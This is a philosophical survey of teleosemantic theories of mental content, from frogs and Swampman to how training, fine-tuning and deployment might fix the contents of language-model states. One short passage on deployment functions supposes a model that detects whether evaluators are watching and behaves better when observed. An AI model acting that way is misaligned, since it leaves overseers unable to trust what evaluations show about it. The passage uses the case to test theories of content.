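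The formula also assumes that people believe things outright. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, who believes p only to degree 0.5 and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if p is false. Her action succeeds if p is false, but she half-believes p. Papineau and other defenders reply that the content is whatever would guarantee success if she held the belief fully, but the paper disputes this. Bence Nanay has tried to save the theory by restricting it to the states that immediately precede an action, and Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel have revised it differently. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that both revisions still have problems.

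### What makes a desire a desire for pie?

The formula explains the truth of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires. But desires have content too, and a naturalist has to explain why the woman's desire is for the pie. The obvious formula for desires is that a desire's object is whatever results from acting on it when the agent's beliefs are true. Each formula then relies on the other, and Papineau compares the pair to a single equation with two unknowns.

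More than one solution fits the two formulas. We could interpret the woman as wanting her keys and believing that they are in the fridge. If that belief is true, walking to the fridge will get her to her keys. When she is dieting, we could interpret her as wanting to avoid her keys, and staying out of the kitchen will achieve that too. As long as we replace pie with keys in both her beliefs and her desires, true beliefs still lead to satisfied desires, so something outside the two formulas has to rule out the keys.

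Whyte replied by starting with "basic" desires, whose contents one can explain without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is for whatever outcome both ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to that outcome, so that the agent is more likely to repeat the behaviour when the desire returns. Eating cherries ends a desire to eat cherries and makes the eater more likely to go back to the same tree next time. A hard blow to the stomach would also end the desire, but it wouldn't reinforce the behaviour that led to the blow. Disappearance and reinforcement can both be explained without mentioning content, so the proposal breaks the circle if it works.

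Whyte saw that what a woman wants can't simply be whatever ends her desire and reinforces what she did. If someone slips cherries into her handbag without her noticing, she has the cherries she wanted, but her desire persists and nothing is reinforced. Good imitation cherries may end her desire for real ones and reinforce her trips to the shop that sells the imitations. Whyte therefore required that the outcome still have both effects however much her perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that nobody can say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the woman wants.

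If a defender defines improvement as the ability to tell more things apart, the content of a desire for cherries would depend on how the woman would react if she could distinguish subatomic particles, which seems irrelevant. A finer palate might also change her desire instead of revealing it, leaving her keen only on cherries of a certain acidity. Some later defenders start instead with inclinations towards sensations, such as a cherry-like taste, and build up the contents of perceptions, beliefs and richer desires in stages. An imitation that tastes right provides the sensation, so it is no longer a counterexample. This seems to meet the objections, but only for creatures that have sensations and learn from them.

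Papineau rejects the whole approach. Eating salted peanuts strengthens the desire for them, and people sometimes stop wanting what they fail to get, so a desire's ending is a poor sign that it has been satisfied. Reinforcement is no better a sign, because he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop but has never come to want visits to the shop for their own sake.

He instead explains desires by selection. A desire's object is the effect because of which natural selection or individual learning favoured the ability to form that desire. If ancestral creatures kept a motivational state because it led them to food, the state is a desire for food, and the formula for belief can start from that content. This excludes the keys, since getting keys is not why hunger persisted.

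Theories that fix content by a history of selection face two problems. One is that people can have desires that none of their ancestors benefited from having, such as wanting to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. The natural answer is that the concepts PHONE, BURY and TREE get their contents from simpler desires and beliefs, and people then recombine them, but no one has worked this out in detail. The other problem is that selection favours a desire because of a whole chain of effects. Hunger leads to eating, which provides nutrients, which aid survival, so the theorist has to explain why hunger is a desire for food and not for nutrients or survival.

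Some beliefs may be biologically useful even when they are false. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't get hurt, because those who believed it didn't flinch. If a belief's truth condition were the circumstance in which having it is biologically useful, this belief would be true even for many people who were about to get hurt. Papineau answers that beliefs normally serve to satisfy desires, and that only this normal purpose matters to content. Someone who wants above all to stay unhurt, and fights because he believes he will, gets what he wants only if that belief is true.

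### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory does not presuppose beliefs and desires. On her view, a representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. *Teleosemantics*, a later chapter by Papineau, holds that these responses determine what the calls represent. Each call is true when the response it prompts is appropriate to the monkeys' survival. In a perceptual system, the producer and the consumer are parts of one animal.

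An item's *function*, for Millikan, is the effect that explains why items of that kind are still around. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and so can fail at it. This is a claim about the past, with no mention of anyone's purposes or thoughts, so it meets the naturalistic condition. To find out what a state R represents, one can then proceed in three steps:

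1. Identify the consumer of R, and the function for which selection preserved consumers of that kind.
2. Consider the past occasions on which responding to states like R helped those consumers to perform that function.
3. Find the condition that explains why the response worked on those occasions, and that did not hold regardless of whether R occurred. This is the content of R.

Millikan says that the consumer performed its function on these occasions in the "Normal" way, and she uses "Normal" in a historical sense. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. The slap can represent danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that diving saved enough beavers when the danger was real. The last clause of the third step keeps oxygen out of the content, because beavers always needed oxygen to escape but there was just as much of it when no beaver slapped.

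Representations usually belong to a system. A honeybee returning to the hive performs a dance whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and the other bees use the dance to guide their flight. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) explains that these flights contribute systematically to survival when the bees go to the place that corresponds to the dance. So a rule pairing dances with places explains the bees' success. The rule assigns a place even to a dance that no bee has performed before, which a theory that only listed past successes could not do.

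### The frog and the fly

The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. When one crosses the frog's field of view, the visual system goes into a certain state, and a prey-catching motor mechanism responds with a strike. The visual system is the producer of that state, and the prey-catching mechanism is its consumer.

That mechanism exists because it fed ancestral frogs when the visual state coincided with food within reach of the tongue. So on Millikan's theory the state represents *frog food here now*, not a pattern of light on the retina, because it was the food that nourished the frogs. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog swallows it, the state has misrepresented the pellet as food, even though the frog's eyes and brain are working normally.

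Eating an infected fly doesn't help a frog survive, and neither does eating a healthy one if a crow is nearby. Karen Neander objected that Millikan's method therefore yields an absurdly specific content, such as *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replied that the visual system could not have the function of producing states that match such a condition, because it receives no information about infections or crows. The reply is reasonable, but it appeals to what the producer can detect. Millikan rejects many readers' interpretation that, on her theory, the consumer alone determines content, and here the input side does seem to help fix it.

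Neander's own theory relies mainly on the input side. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Natural selection can favour a response only to things that causally affect the system. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but the fly's nutritional value does not. So the state represents *small, dark, moving thing*, and it is accurate when it occurs in response to the pellet. On her theory, the state can still be inaccurate, as it is when it causes frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, to snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs.

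Light reaching the retina also affects the visual system, so Neander adds a condition about distance. Natural selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round, so the state represents the moving thing.

Paul Pietroski devised a story that seems to favour Neander's approach. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads solely for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have met a snorf, and will eagerly run towards a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of them. On Neander's theory, B represents red,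 which is surely the more natural description. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu, and asks how else a tortoise could recognise something as food, since being nutritious is not a visible property.

*How Frogs See the World* recommends asking which contents fit the best scientific explanations of what real animals do, since intuitions about imaginary animals settle little. The paper argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because the content the theory assigns includes *frog food* and leaves out *small, dark and moving*. Theories of vision normally hold that an animal represents how a thing looks before it represents the thing's less visible properties. An explanation of why the frog strikes at the pellet needs to mention only how the pellet looks.

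This seems right about explanations of how the frog sees. But the fly's look helps explain why striking keeps frogs alive only because things that looked that way were usually food. Neander's theory also relies on this fact, since the frog's visual system would never have acquired its function if the resulting strikes had not fed frogs. In her theory, the state has content at all because of its effects, but its causes determine which content it has.

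### Can selection distinguish what always goes together?

Fodor thought that selection could support neither verdict. Suppose that in the frog's pond every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every such thing is a fly. A mechanism that catches one then also catches the other, and frogs with the mechanism do equally well however we describe it. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor grants that the phrase "selected for" distinguishes the two, since a mechanism selected for catching flies need not be one selected for catching "ambient black nuisances". But he held that selection itself is not sensitive to the difference, because it is a mindless process that only leaves some animals with more offspring than others. On Fodor's view, then, the frog's history makes neither *fly* nor *small, dark, moving thing* the content of its state.

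The usual reply is that the distinction can be based on causes and doesn't require a mind. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. A small red ball would also have fallen through, while a larger green one would have stuck. The toy therefore selects *for* smallness, though the result is also a selection *of* green balls.

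In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) applies the same reasoning to the frog. Being a black speck plays no direct part in how a strike of the tongue leads to the next generation of frogs, whereas nourishing the frog does. *Darwin and Disjunction* adds that biologists need such distinctions. A trait counts as the solution to a problem only under some descriptions of it, and the generalisations of foraging theory, the study of how animals search for food, depend on using the right descriptions.

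This reply works in cases like Fodor's pond, where the properties only happen to occur together, so we can ask what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. It doesn't help with *triangle* and *trilateral*, because nothing could have had one property without the other. Even for the frog, it leaves two questions open.

The first concerns which part of the causal story matters. Neander has described an antelope population in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. It increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and eventually led to more offspring. Natural selection favoured the new form for all of these effects. Likewise, in the frog's case, the look of the fly caused the strike and the nutrients in the fly caused the benefit, and both are causes of the mechanism's survival. Causal explanation excludes descriptions that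 play no part in explaining that survival, but it does not decide between the fly's look, which Neander picks, and its nutrients, which Millikan picks.

The benefit can also be described in more than one way. Millikan admits that the cause could be the presence of a fly, of nutrition for a frog or of certain protein molecules, and that there is probably no principle for choosing among them. She calls this vagueness and thinks it is harmless because it is local. Uncertainty about whether the frog represents flies or protein does not spread to the contents of its other states, as it would if each content depended on all the others.

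### Task functions

Nicholas Shea's theory is more general, and doesn't require that a system divide neatly into producers and consumers, which few brains do. Shea argues that a complete causal account of a system's inner workings could leave out content, but that content is still worth attributing because it explains how those workings enable the system to deal with its surroundings.

Shea starts with what a system achieves. An outcome is one of its *task functions* if the system produces it robustly and something has stabilised it. A system produces an outcome robustly if it can do so in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes passes, if only just. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, as can learning from feedback or the outcome's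 contribution to the system's own survival. Shea also accepts deliberate design as a source of functions. The next section covers whether training supplies a neural network with any.

A state's content then comes from the relations to the world that help explain how the system performs its task functions. Often these are correlations. The frog's visual state correlates with small dark things, flies, food and patterns of light on the retina. According to Shea (2018), *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the correlation that fixes content is one whose role in the explanation is unmediated, meaning that it doesn't depend on a further correlation. The state's correlation with a pattern of light explains why the frog gets fed, but only because such patterns correlate with prey. The correlation with prey needs no such link. In other cases the relevant relation is a correspondence of structure,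 like the one between a map and a town.

Shea does not expect a theory to choose a single English phrase for the frog's state. It should exclude contents that would spoil the explanation of the animal's behaviour, such as patterns of light, or strange compounds like *fly or lead pellet*. But if the frog would behave the same whether its state meant *fly* or *flying food*, leaving that undecided is a merit of the theory. States that guide behaviour in more varied ways can have more precise contents. Shea also limits the theory to states simpler than conscious thoughts and ordinary beliefs, so the imprecision need not extend to what people believe about flies.

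Many philosophers want more than this, and some have proposed *fly*, or *small, dark, moving food*, as the one correct answer. Shea's position seems more sensible. English has words for distinctions that a frog's nervous system cannot make, so it would be surprising if evolution had determined which of those words applies.

### Using a representation wrongly

Robert Cummins raised a more general objection to use theories in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). He distinguished a representation's content from its *target*, which is what a system uses it to represent on a particular occasion. He thought an error is a mismatch between the two. Suppose a tourist tries to find his way around Lyon with a map of Paris. The map may be accurate, and his mistake is applying it to the wrong city. But if use determined content, using the map for Lyon would make it a map of Lyon. It might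 be a very inaccurate map of Lyon, but we couldn't say that he had applied an accurate map to the wrong city.

Teleosemantics has an answer to this, because it holds that content is fixed by past use rather than present use. The frog that swallows a pellet uses its visual state just as it would for a fly, but the state's content comes from the uses that fed the frog's ancestors, and by that standard the present use is a mistake. This answer depends on the historical notion of function. Cummins himself had proposed a different notion, on which an item's function is what it actually contributes to the abilities of the system that contains it. A part that can't make its contribution then has no such function, so misuse is again hard to describe.

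The historical notion allows for errors by one frog, or by most frogs most of the time, but it leaves less room for a whole lineage that has always used a representation wrongly and prospered from doing so. On Millikan's theory, the use that benefited the ancestors shows what the representation means. Someone who thinks that the kimu see red, and that avoiding snorf is a lucky by-product, will think the theory assigns the wrong content to their representation.

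### Swampman

Theories that rely on history notoriously imply that an exact physical copy of a thinker could have no beliefs. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide and by coincidence form such a copy of him. Swampman walks into Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his parts has a historical function, and on standard versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs about his friends or anything else. Yet every state in his brain has the same effects as its counterpart in Davidson's. If these theories are right, a state's present output-side role is not enough to give it content, because its content depends on the effects of earlier states of the same kind.

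Many people find it unbelievable that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is mistaken, and that thought may have a nature that reflection alone doesn't reveal. Before chemistry, people could likewise imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but since water is H₂O, no such thing could exist. Papineau has argued that his theory concerns what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that admitting Swampman could have thoughts means giving up the claim that having a thought consists in having a selected function.

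Millikan also doubts that the case deserves much weight, because if an organism's apparently rational behaviour were an accident, we would have no reason to expect it to continue for another minute. This argument concerns what we could reasonably predict, but in the story Swampman goes on behaving like Davidson by stipulation.

Other theorists change the theory. Nanay drops history and ties functions to what would contribute to an organism's fitness, so Swampman has contents from the start. Critics have attacked the notion of function this requires. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, still requires a causal reason for a structure's continued presence, but argues that Swampman's states would soon have one. Shea's theory supports a similar conclusion, because it allows functions to come from learning and from contributions to an individual's own survival. Once looking before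 he crosses the road has kept Swampman alive for a while, the states that guide this habit have begun to acquire a history of their own.

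## Do training and deployment give a network's states functions that fix content?

Unlike Swampman, a trained neural network has a past. Engineers start with random *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and a program adjusts them over many examples until the network does well at some task. If this process is enough like natural selection, the network's states have functions of the kind Millikan and Shea describe. Landau and Keren think Shea's theory, on which learning can confer functions, may extend to language models. But even if a state in a language model has a function, that function might be to track words, the things they are about, or what people think of those things.

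### Gradient descent as selection

In *pre-training*, the first phase of training, a language model predicts the next token in a huge body of text. The *loss* on one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "mat", the loss is about 1.61 if the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.2, and about 1.39 if it gave 0.25. The training program then uses *gradient descent*, which means it calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

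The calculation runs backwards from the output. Take a unit with activation a, and let w be one of the weights that feed directly into it. The effect of w on the loss L is then

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂w.

The first factor measures how the unit affects the loss, and the second measures how w affects the unit. The first depends on the later layers and the logits. If a higher activation would have made the right token more probable, the program adjusts w so that the unit becomes more active on similar inputs. If the unit made no difference to the prediction, the first factor is zero and the example contributes nothing to the change in w. A state's output-side role is therefore part of the formula that shapes whether the network keeps producing that state.

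*Features*, the directions in activation space that researchers treat as single meaningful elements, arise in this way. Researchers have identified millions of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody programmed them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training as a form of selection that tests each feature by the consequences of the predictions it leads to.

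Natural selection needs a population of variants, some of which leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent instead changes a single network, by calculating what a small change would do, without trying out rival networks. Anyone who thinks that functions require differential reproduction will deny that training confers them. But most defenders of teleosemantics already accept that learning can confer functions, and learning also changes a single animal. The historical notion of function requires only that a state is there now because of what states of that kind did earlier, and gradient descent seems to meet this requirement. On this notion, some states still lack functions, because training can produce a state as a side effect of changes that helped for other reasons, much as Sober's toy collects green balls because they are small.

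In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) argues that training helps fix the content of states in simple networks. A state's content depends partly on the circumstances in which the state developed. The network's inputs and outputs also help determine the content. Shea considers weakening this dependence on history but keeps it, because without it there would be less reason to ascribe any content to the network's states.

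Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, thinks that teleosemantics starts too late, because it takes for granted a system already organised to use representations. Learning can produce *statistical encodings*, states that compress regularities in data. Wu asks how a system first comes to use a state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and not just to its place in a statistical space. Wu also requires that a state be able to fail by a standard set by the system's own organisation. This second requirement counts somewhat against a deployed model, since a wrong prediction usually no longer changes its weights. The demand for sensitivity to content seems too strong, though, because states in a brain also affect one another through their physical properties, and Fodor thought that this was how thinking worked.

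### What is a word embedding about?

Before large language models, researchers used simpler algorithms to produce *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that stand in for words. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to one of these algorithms. An earlier talk with the same title (Mallory 2023) took Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, as its main example. Word2Vec is a good place to start because it has far fewer parts than a modern language model.

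In the common version of Word2Vec called skip-gram, each word has one list of numbers, v, for when it is the word under consideration, and another, u, for when it is a possible neighbour. The program takes a word from a text, such as "bread", and a word that occurs near it, such as "butter". It also picks a few words at random, such as "senate". It then adjusts the numbers to raise the score u · v for "bread" with "butter" and lower it for "bread" with "senate". (The score is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) describes the two adjustments as a pull and a push. With long enough lists and enough training, the score for a word w and a neighbour c approaches

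u · v = ln [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − ln k.

Here P(w, c) is the frequency with which the two words occur together, P(w) and P(c) are their separate frequencies, and k is the number of random words for each real neighbour. The first term is zero when the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

Millikan's method for finding a state's content applies to this program quite easily:

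1. The consumer of the embedding for "bread" is the stage that scores possible neighbours. Training shaped this stage to give high scores to words that really do occur near "bread".
2. On the occasions when the stage succeeded, the embedding led it to give "butter" a high score, and "butter" was there in the text.
3. This worked because "bread" occurs near "butter" more often than chance would predict. The embedding therefore represents facts of this kind about the word "bread".

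Mallory similarly concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. Bread itself is one of the causes of the program's success, since people write about bread and butter together partly because they eat them together. But the program would have done equally well on a forged text about an imaginary food if the words occurred in the same patterns. The food explains the program's success only through the text, so Shea's requirement that the relevant relation be unmediated also favours content about the text.

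Mallory classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for states, such as a bee's dance, that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. An embedding's directive content would presumably be something like *give these words high scores*. If so, we needn't choose between *triangle* and *say yes* as the content of H in the toy network, since a state in such a simple system could have both descriptive and directive content.

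Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for *iconic* representation, because transforming one embedding into another corresponds to transforming its content, just as rotating a bee's dance changes the direction it indicates. In many sets of embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". If embeddings describe contexts, this step corresponds to a regular difference in the contexts in which the words appear, rather than to a difference of sex. But Mallory separates the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so the two may need different treatment.

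### Text, the world and human raters

A large language model also learns by predicting words, so the same reasoning suggests that its states are about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some of these states are about the world. They require that a state carry information about the thing it represents, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and that training or evolution selected the state because it carried that information. They think the first requirement is fairly easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text, and most people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly.

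For the second condition they rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable chatbot. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and a program adjusts the model to give answers that score well. Raters are usually told to favor helpful, harmless and accurate answers. If some states persist through training because they help the model answer accurately, their success depends on how the world is, and they acquire the function of carrying information about it.

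More tentatively, they argue that pre-training may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position of the pieces, and these states affect which moves it predicts. The text never describes the board, so the states seem to have content about something beyond the text. But under fixed rules, the moves so far completely determine the position. "This square is occupied" and "The moves so far are of such-and-such a kind" are therefore true in exactly the same cases, as with *triangle* and *trilateral*, and we can't tell from the model's success in prediction which of the two its state represents.

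*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives a different account of both phases. In this account, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in annotations of the model's outputs.

A good argument supports the second claim. A fly nourishes a frog whatever anyone thinks of the fly, but training strengthens the states that produced a true answer only if a rater approves of the answer. If the raters all believe a popular myth, training will strengthen states that lead the model to repeat it. The facts explain why a state persists only because raters usually know them, so by Shea's standard the raters' opinions are the better candidate for the state's content.

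Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a teacher's approval also shapes how a child uses the word "whale", yet nobody concludes that the child is thinking about the teacher's opinions. Raters also make different mistakes, so a state that tracks the facts may earn more approval overall than one that tracks any particular rater's beliefs. This reply is reasonable where mistakes are scattered, but it doesn't help where most raters make the same one. The child can also learn about whales by looking at them. Where a network's answers were checked only against people's opinions, the case for content about opinions seems stronger.

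The worry about approval is weaker when success depends on something else. If a model learns to write programs that must pass automatic tests, a rater's false belief about a program won't make the program run. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that learn to control robots from images, language and records of movement. Some of these models' states survive because they help choose actions that change the world in the intended way. Attaching a camera or a robotic body to a language model wouldn't be enough, since the model's states also need the right learning history.

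*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also objects to the argument from fine-tuning on the grounds that pre-training accounts for most of what is impressive about language models, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether they have content. This objection isn't very persuasive. Fine-tuning has become more important to what models can do, and even training that adds little ability might supply content, since a frog's visual state can have content without being impressive. Conversely, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have some kinds of competence about the world, including understanding, even if its states aren't directed at the world.

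A naturalist should worry more about the word "accurate". An answer is accurate or inaccurate only because its words mean something, so an explanation that mentions accuracy already relies on the content of English sentences. This makes the model's content depend on that of its users and raters, though the explanation isn't circular, because English had its meanings before there were any language models. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that a language model's history of selection gets its connection to the world only from human raters. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu thinks it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language.

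### Functions that people confer

Philosophers call content *derived* if something has it because of what thinkers believe or intend, as a percent sign does, and *original* if it doesn't depend on a thinker in this way. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) accepts a dependence on people's intentions from the start. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from an item's history.) The paper proposes that *deployment functions* fix the content of AI systems' states, and defines them at two levels:

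- A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

The second definition faces the difficulty that engineers don't design a network's internal states and often don't know what these do, so it's hard to see how they could intend anything for them. Hurshman had concluded that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but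 they wanted the concrete to survive in the sea. The paper argues that forming the structures was a function of the minerals because this was how the minerals contributed to the intended purpose.

The proposal aims to satisfy three desiderata. The first is normativity, which requires that a component can malfunction and not merely play a different causal role. Cummins's notion of function lacks this, but on this proposal the system is *supposed* to do what people deploy it for, so a part that stops contributing has malfunctioned. The second is misrepresentation, which requires that a component with the function of carrying information about something misrepresents when it fails to carry it. Historical functions satisfy both.

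The third desideratum is explanatory relevance, where the paper claims an advantage. Researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to predict its failures or make it serve people better, so they care about what the states do in its present use. Suppose two models have exactly the same weights, but one reached them through fine-tuning for accuracy and the other by an extraordinary coincidence during pre-training. Every state has the same effects in both. If some states get their content from fine-tuning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, their counterparts in the second model lack that content. This difference doesn't help anyone predict what the two models will do next.

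This account falls on the second horn of the dilemma about describing effects, because it relies on people's intentions, which have content. Those intentions do provide distinctions that are hard to find in the wiring. If a teacher uses the toy network to pick out triangles and has never thought about trilaterals, the network's function is to pick out triangles. It is less clear that H's function is equally specific, since one could equally say that H helps by becoming active for figures with three sides.

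Relying on intentions seems acceptable for artefacts such as thermometers. The account can't be extended to people's own thoughts, because nobody deployed John to think about the sun. So deployment functions don't compete with Millikan's theory as an account of minds. They also don't support the claim that effects alone fix content, since the same machine can have different contents when different people deploy it. Ruyant finds a similar dependence on makers in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*. Ruyant argues that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, in the sense in which a scientific model represents something, and that the model's makers construct this class.

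However, the emphasis on intended use makes the third desideratum harder to meet. Training might leave a model with a state that tracks whether evaluators are watching, and the model might behave better when they are. If the state contributes nothing to the model's intended uses, it has no deployment function, and so no content about evaluators. Yet a researcher trying to predict the model's failures would want to describe the state as being about evaluators. A historical theory can assign it that content, provided that the state survived training because behaving well under observation earned rewards.

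### A chatbot that repeats a myth

Suppose a company pre-trains a model on text, fine-tunes it with human raters and deploys it to answer factual questions. When the model is answering a yes-or-no question and an internal state K is active, K raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". A user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. It isn't, but suppose most of the training text repeated the myth and most of the raters believed it. K becomes active, and the model answers "Yes".

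| Basis of K's content | Content of K on this occasion | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Success in predicting text | "Yes" usually follows text like this | Yes |
| Fine-tuning towards human beliefs | People believe that the Wall is visible from the Moon | Yes |
| Selection for accurate answers | The Wall is visible from the Moon | No |
| Deployment to answer factual questions | The Wall is visible from the Moon | No |

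The first row extends to a whole language model the kind of content that Mallory finds in embeddings, the second follows *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, and the third follows Coelho Mollo and Millière. Training rewarded a false answer to this question, so on the third account K misrepresents the Wall only if its function comes from its record over many questions and it survived because it was useful for giving true answers. English sentences may also be unable to express any of these contents exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that training might give a model's states "alien" contents that match no human concept.

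The last two rows give K the same content, but they could differ if the same model were used for something else. If a linguist used the model only to study which words tend to follow which, K's deployment content would become *"Yes" usually follows text like this*. Its content in the third row would stay the same because its history would not change.

All four rows are compatible with the same effects, so examining what K now does would not settle which is right. To choose between the second and third rows, a researcher could search the fine-tuning records for questions that most raters got wrong and check whether training made K follow their mistakes or the facts. To assess the fourth row, she would have to find out what the company and its customers want the chatbot to do.

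## Can a model's beliefs be read off its behaviour?

A chatbot that answers "Yes" when a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon seems to believe a myth. Most people would say so without looking inside the network for a state like K. According to *interpretationism*, they don't need to look, because a system's beliefs are those it has under the best rationalising interpretation of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this requires only patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole, not any particular kind of internal state. Interpretationism could therefore be right about what the chatbot believes even if nothing settles what K represents.

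### Solving for beliefs and desires together

Davidson called his project of interpreting people from their behaviour "radical interpretation". Lewis allowed the interpreter to use physical facts as well. He imagined starting with those facts about a man called Karl and having to "solve for the rest", a phrase Chalmers quotes. Daniel Dennett's method, the *intentional stance*, is less demanding. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes a passage in which Dennett tells the interpreter to treat the object as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them.

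Beliefs and desires have to be worked out together. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes two definitions from Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition relies on the other, and much the same circularity was a problem for success semantics. Interpretationists accept the circularity and look for the combination of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of the agent, but the agent's choices alone don't determine a single combination.

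Suppose Karl can take one of two free betting slips on a race between two horses, Ash and Birch. One slip pays £12 if Ash wins, and the other pays £12 if Birch wins. He takes the Ash slip. The table gives two interpretations of his choice, using *credence* to mean a degree of belief from 0 to 1.

| | Credence that Ash wins | Value of £12 if Ash wins | Value of £12 if Birch wins | Expected value of Ash slip | Expected value of Birch slip |
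|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 | 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 |
| Second interpretation | 0.4 | 24 | 4 | 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

On the first interpretation, Karl thinks Ash will probably win, and the money matters equally to him whether she wins or loses. On the second, he thinks Ash will probably lose, but her owner is a friend who would celebrate a win with an expensive trip, and Karl would need the money to go along. Offering him more bets on the race won't show which interpretation is right. If an interpreter changes Karl's credence in an outcome from p to q, and multiplies the value of everything he could gain or lose in that outcome by p/q, then credence times value stays the same, and Karl's choices all stay the same too.

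Interpretationists break such ties with the *principle of charity*. In Lewis's version, the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life so far. If he has watched Ash beat Birch in eight of their last ten races, and doesn't know her owner, the first interpretation is better. In Davidson's version, the interpreter should interpret people as mostly consistent and mostly right. A charitable interpreter can still attribute false beliefs. If someone had shown Karl forged results, the interpreter would credit him with the false belief that his evidence supports.

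The best argument for interpretationism is that people are good at predicting what friends and strangers will do from their beliefs and desires, while knowing almost nothing about brains. If a visitor from another planet traded with us, argued with us and kept her appointments, we would credit her with beliefs before anyone knew what was in her head, and we would be unlikely to change our minds on learning that it was silicon.

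Interpretationism also answers Fodor's demand for a principle for deciding which roles count. All of the behaviour counts, but only insofar as it affects which overall interpretation is best. A small oddity rarely changes that, so one eccentric inference about dogs needn't give someone a different concept of dogs.

### Interpreting a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, but they leave open whether the models' behaviour is organised enough for them to have beliefs and desires. One worry is that a language model can only produce text. They reply that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing might still have beliefs and desires.

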